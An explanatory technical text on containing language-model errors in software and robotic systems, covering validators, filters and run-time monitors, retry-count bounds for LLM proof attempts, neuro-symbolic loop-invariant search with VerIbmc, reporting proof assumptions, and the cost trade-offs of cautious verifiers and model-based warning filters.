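Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, review ways to keep a model's errors from causing harm in systems such as robots. They describe three mechanisms that work however unreliable the model is:

- A *validator* checks a plan or program before use. It must never approve one that violates the requirement.
- A *filter* changes an unsafe action just before the system carries it out. It can block only the violations that its own model of the system predicts.
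- A *monitor* watches the system while it runs and hands control to a simpler routine when trouble is near. It must do so early enough for that routine to work.

The threshold at which a monitor must act can be calculated. Suppose that `highest` is part of a heater control, damage starts at 100 degrees, and the temperature can rise by 2 degrees per second. The monitor checks once per second, and the temperature can keep rising for 4 seconds after the monitor cuts the power. The temperature can therefore rise by another 2 × (1 + 4) = 10 degrees after crossing the threshold, so the threshold must be 90 degrees or lower. The rate of 2 degrees per second is itself an environment assumption, and if the true rate is higher, the monitor may act too late.

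A monitor can make a heater safe by switching it off. An aircraft in flight can't switch off its controls, so it needs a second controller that can keep it flying, and somebody has to verify that controller too. Some damage can't be undone, so a monitor that detects a leaked password after the program has sent it is too late. A timer that goes off exactly at a deadline is also too late, because the fallback needs time to run. If the doubling loop has 475 cycles in total, nine iterations of 50 cycles leave only 25 for the counter and the fallback.

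Like a proof, a run-time check can't make up for a specification that doesn't mention broken sensors.

When no sound check is available, a system can hand doubtful cases to a person. Samani and Atkeson describe KnowNo, a robot planner in which a model scores several possible next actions. Its developers set a score threshold using example instructions with known right answers, so that the right action scores above it in, say, 90% of cases. If exactly one action passes, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the user. The 90% is an average that holds only if new instructions resemble the examples, and it doesn't certify any particular action.

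### When to stop retrying

*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to plan how many attempts a language model will need. Its mathematical model has four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding loop invariants and passing the solver's final check. Each attempt completes the current stage with probability δ. If an attempt fails, the language model tries the same stage again.

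Let T be the average number of attempts per stage. The first attempt always takes place, and with probability 1 − δ the stage then starts over, so

T = 1 + (1 − δ)T, which gives T = 1/δ.

If each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, four stages take 4/δ attempts on average, or 20 when δ = 0.2. If the stages have different probabilities δᵢ, the average is the sum of 1/δᵢ over the stages, which is at most 4/δ as long as every δᵢ is at least δ. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 give an average of 9.2 attempts.

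An average is a poor place to stop. The chance that the process is still unfinished after k attempts is the chance of fewer than four successes:

P(unfinished) = Σ C(k, i) δⁱ (1 − δ)^(k−i), for i = 0 to 3

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i attempts out of k. With δ = 0.2, this is 41% after 20 attempts. It falls below 1% only after 47, which matches the 99th percentile in simulations by Dantas and colleagues. Their theorem also includes a simpler formula for long runs, but it is wrong. It puts the chance of needing more than 47 attempts at no more than 0.06%, when the true figure is about 0.9%.

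The larger problem is that δ must be above zero. Suppose a developer asks a model to prove that the doubling loop never needs more than nine iterations. The claim is false for n = 1000, so a sound checker rejects every proof, δ is zero, and 4/δ is undefined. δ is also zero if the claim is true but the model cannot prove it. All 90,000 simulated runs finished, but only because the simulation, which used no language model or verifier, gave every stage at least a 0.1 chance of success.

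Dantas and colleagues suggest resetting the model's context if its recent success rate drops below 0.3. This may help a model that is stuck, but a low success rate doesn't show whether the task is hard or impossible. Searching for a counterexample can sometimes settle that. For the doubling loop, n = 1000 is a counterexample, so the task is impossible.

Otherwise, each failure is evidence that the task may be impossible. Suppose that 80% of tasks are solvable with a 50% chance per attempt, and the other 20% are impossible. After k failures, the chance that the task is solvable is

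0.8 · 0.5^k / (0.8 · 0.5^k + 0.2).

| Failures so far | Chance that the task is solvable | Chance that the next attempt works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 33% | 17% |
| 5 | 11% | 6% |
| 8 | 1.5% | 0.8% |

If an attempt costs 10 cents and a proof would save $10 of an engineer's time, another attempt is worthwhile only while its chance of success is above 1%. The system should therefore stop after eight failures and report "unknown". This calculation assumes that the check is sound. If a model is the judge, each retry also gives a wrong answer another chance to be approved, so the limit should be lower.

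### Using a model only for what remains

Conventional tools can often do much of the work before a model makes its first attempt. Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, built VerIbmc on this principle. It looks for loop invariants in three phases:

1. The model checker ESBMC tries to decide the program alone.
2. VerIbmc lists simple comparisons between the loop's variables and constants. ESBMC keeps the ones it can prove and tries to finish the proof with them.
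3. A language model suggests invariants. If a suggestion fails, VerIbmc splits it up, and ESBMC keeps the parts it can prove.

One test program starts with x = 1 and an unknown y. While x is at most 10, it sets y to 10 − x and then adds 1 to x. The goal is to prove that y is below 10 when the loop ends. The second phase produces at most 60 comparisons, of which x ≥ 1 and x ≥ 0 can be proved but are not enough to prove the goal. In the third phase, the model might suggest that y = 0 and that either x = 1 or x + y = 11. ESBMC rejects the first claim, because y = 0 may be false at the start, and keeps the second. The loop ends with x above 10, so x + y = 11 must hold and y is at most 0, which proves the goal.

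Of 499 test problems, ESBMC solved 114 alone and the simple comparisons solved another 75, so 38% needed no language model. Another 248 needed one, and no model or strategy solved the other 62. The best single setup, with the open model GPT-OSS-120B, solved 431. The conventional steps mainly help weaker models, raising the total from 307 to 342 for Llama-3.1-8B but only from 428 to 431 for GPT-OSS-120B.

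VerIbmc also shows that the chance of success varies between rounds. Of the problems that a model solved, it solved 65.1% in the first round. At that rate, five rounds would have solved 99.5% of them, but they solved 85.1%, and ten rounds solved only 88%. One problem took 171 rounds. Stopping after ten rounds would save a lot of computing time but lose about one in eight of these proofs. Part of this variation comes from combining the results of strong and weak models.

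An older experiment shows why the language model is still worth keeping. In tests by Kamath and colleagues, the conventional verifier Ultimate solved 430 of 469 programs, while their system with GPT-4 solved 398. But GPT-4 solved 31 of the 39 that Ultimate could not, so using both would have solved 461. One of those 31 programs counts x down from n to 0 while counting y up, and the missing invariant was x + y = n.

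The same order can make a strict verifier less frustrating. *Keel* (2026) discusses projects in which the Linux kernel first runs its usual analysis on an eBPF program and checks a proof from the user only if that analysis fails. Such proofs allowed the kernel to accept thousands of safe programs that it had rejected before.

### Keeping assumptions visible

A report that leaves out the assumptions behind a proof claims more than the verifier proved. For the loop in `highest`, an honest report could look like this:

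```text
Claim:       the loop runs at most 7 times
Status:      proved, if the assumption is true
Assumption:  n <= 8
Source:      a language model; nobody has confirmed it
Run-time check:  none
If false:    this bound and all timing results that use it are invalid
```

The assumptions have to be stated wherever the result is used. If a proof that the heater control meets its deadline uses the bound of 7, it also depends on n ≤ 8, even if the number 8 appears nowhere in the control code.

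Dall'Olio's plugin lists everything it trusts, and he also reports where each bound comes from. The worst-case figure for a function that empties a queue in a communication chip is 309 units, based on 16 iterations that he marks as a hardware assumption. The worst-case figure for a function that reads a buffer is 838 units, based on 64 iterations that the plugin derived itself. An engineer who switches to a chip with a longer queue can therefore see that the figure of 309 needs to be rechecked. VerIbmc's total needs a similar note, since 14 of its 431 solutions are valid only if integers cannot overflow.

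Developers also need to know why a verifier rejected an artifact. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) reports that the kernel's error message names the operation at which verification stopped, but not which fact the verifier needed or where in the program that fact stopped being provable. The developer has to work out the real cause from a long log. In one case, the source code was correct, but compiling it without optimisation made the verifier report an invalid memory access.

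### Is caution worth the cost?

Cautious tools can create a lot of unnecessary work. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 code changes that developers made because the kernel's verifier had rejected safe eBPF programs. The developers of one program had to split it into seven parts. This extra work may make it seem better to let a capable model decide.

With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT removed 102 false alarms and no confirmed bugs from the Android driver warnings, while Codex with cautious instructions removed 123 false alarms and 11 bugs. As a rough estimate, if reviewing each warning takes two hours, EVIDENT saves 204 hours and Codex saves 268. Codex saves 64 more hours but misses 11 bugs, so it is the better choice only if missing a bug does less harm than spending about six more hours on review. Missing an exploitable memory error in a phone almost certainly does more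 harm than that.

The result depends on how common real bugs are. In that test, one warning in five was real. If only 10 of 1,000 warnings were real and the error rates stayed the same, Codex would save about 265 more hours than EVIDENT and miss about three more bugs. The break-even point would rise to just under 100 hours per missed bug. EVIDENT missed none of the 40 bugs in the test, but its true miss rate could still be 7%, which would raise the break-even point to about 130 hours. Letting the model decide could then be reasonable for minor bugs in an internal tool.

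A fallible check isn't always worth running. Samani and Atkeson discuss an early experiment in which GPT-4 judged 100 plans for stacking blocks, 45 of them invalid. It stopped only 7 of the invalid plans and rejected 1 valid one, whereas a conventional validator stops all 45. The 100 checks are worthwhile only if the benefit of stopping 7 invalid plans outweighs the resources the checks use and the loss of 1 valid plan.

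The comparison of review hours also assumes that somebody reads every remaining warning. EVIDENT leaves 98 of the original 200 warnings and Codex leaves 66, but a team with only 100 hours can read 50. Reading in random order, it would find about 20 bugs on EVIDENT's list and 22 on Codex's, so EVIDENT, the more cautious filter, would do slightly worse. The team can avoid this by using Codex's classifications to sort EVIDENT's list instead of shortening it. If it starts with the warnings that Codex classifies as real, it should find at least 22 bugs in the same 100 hours, and the 11 bugs that Codex would have deleted stay on the list for later review.
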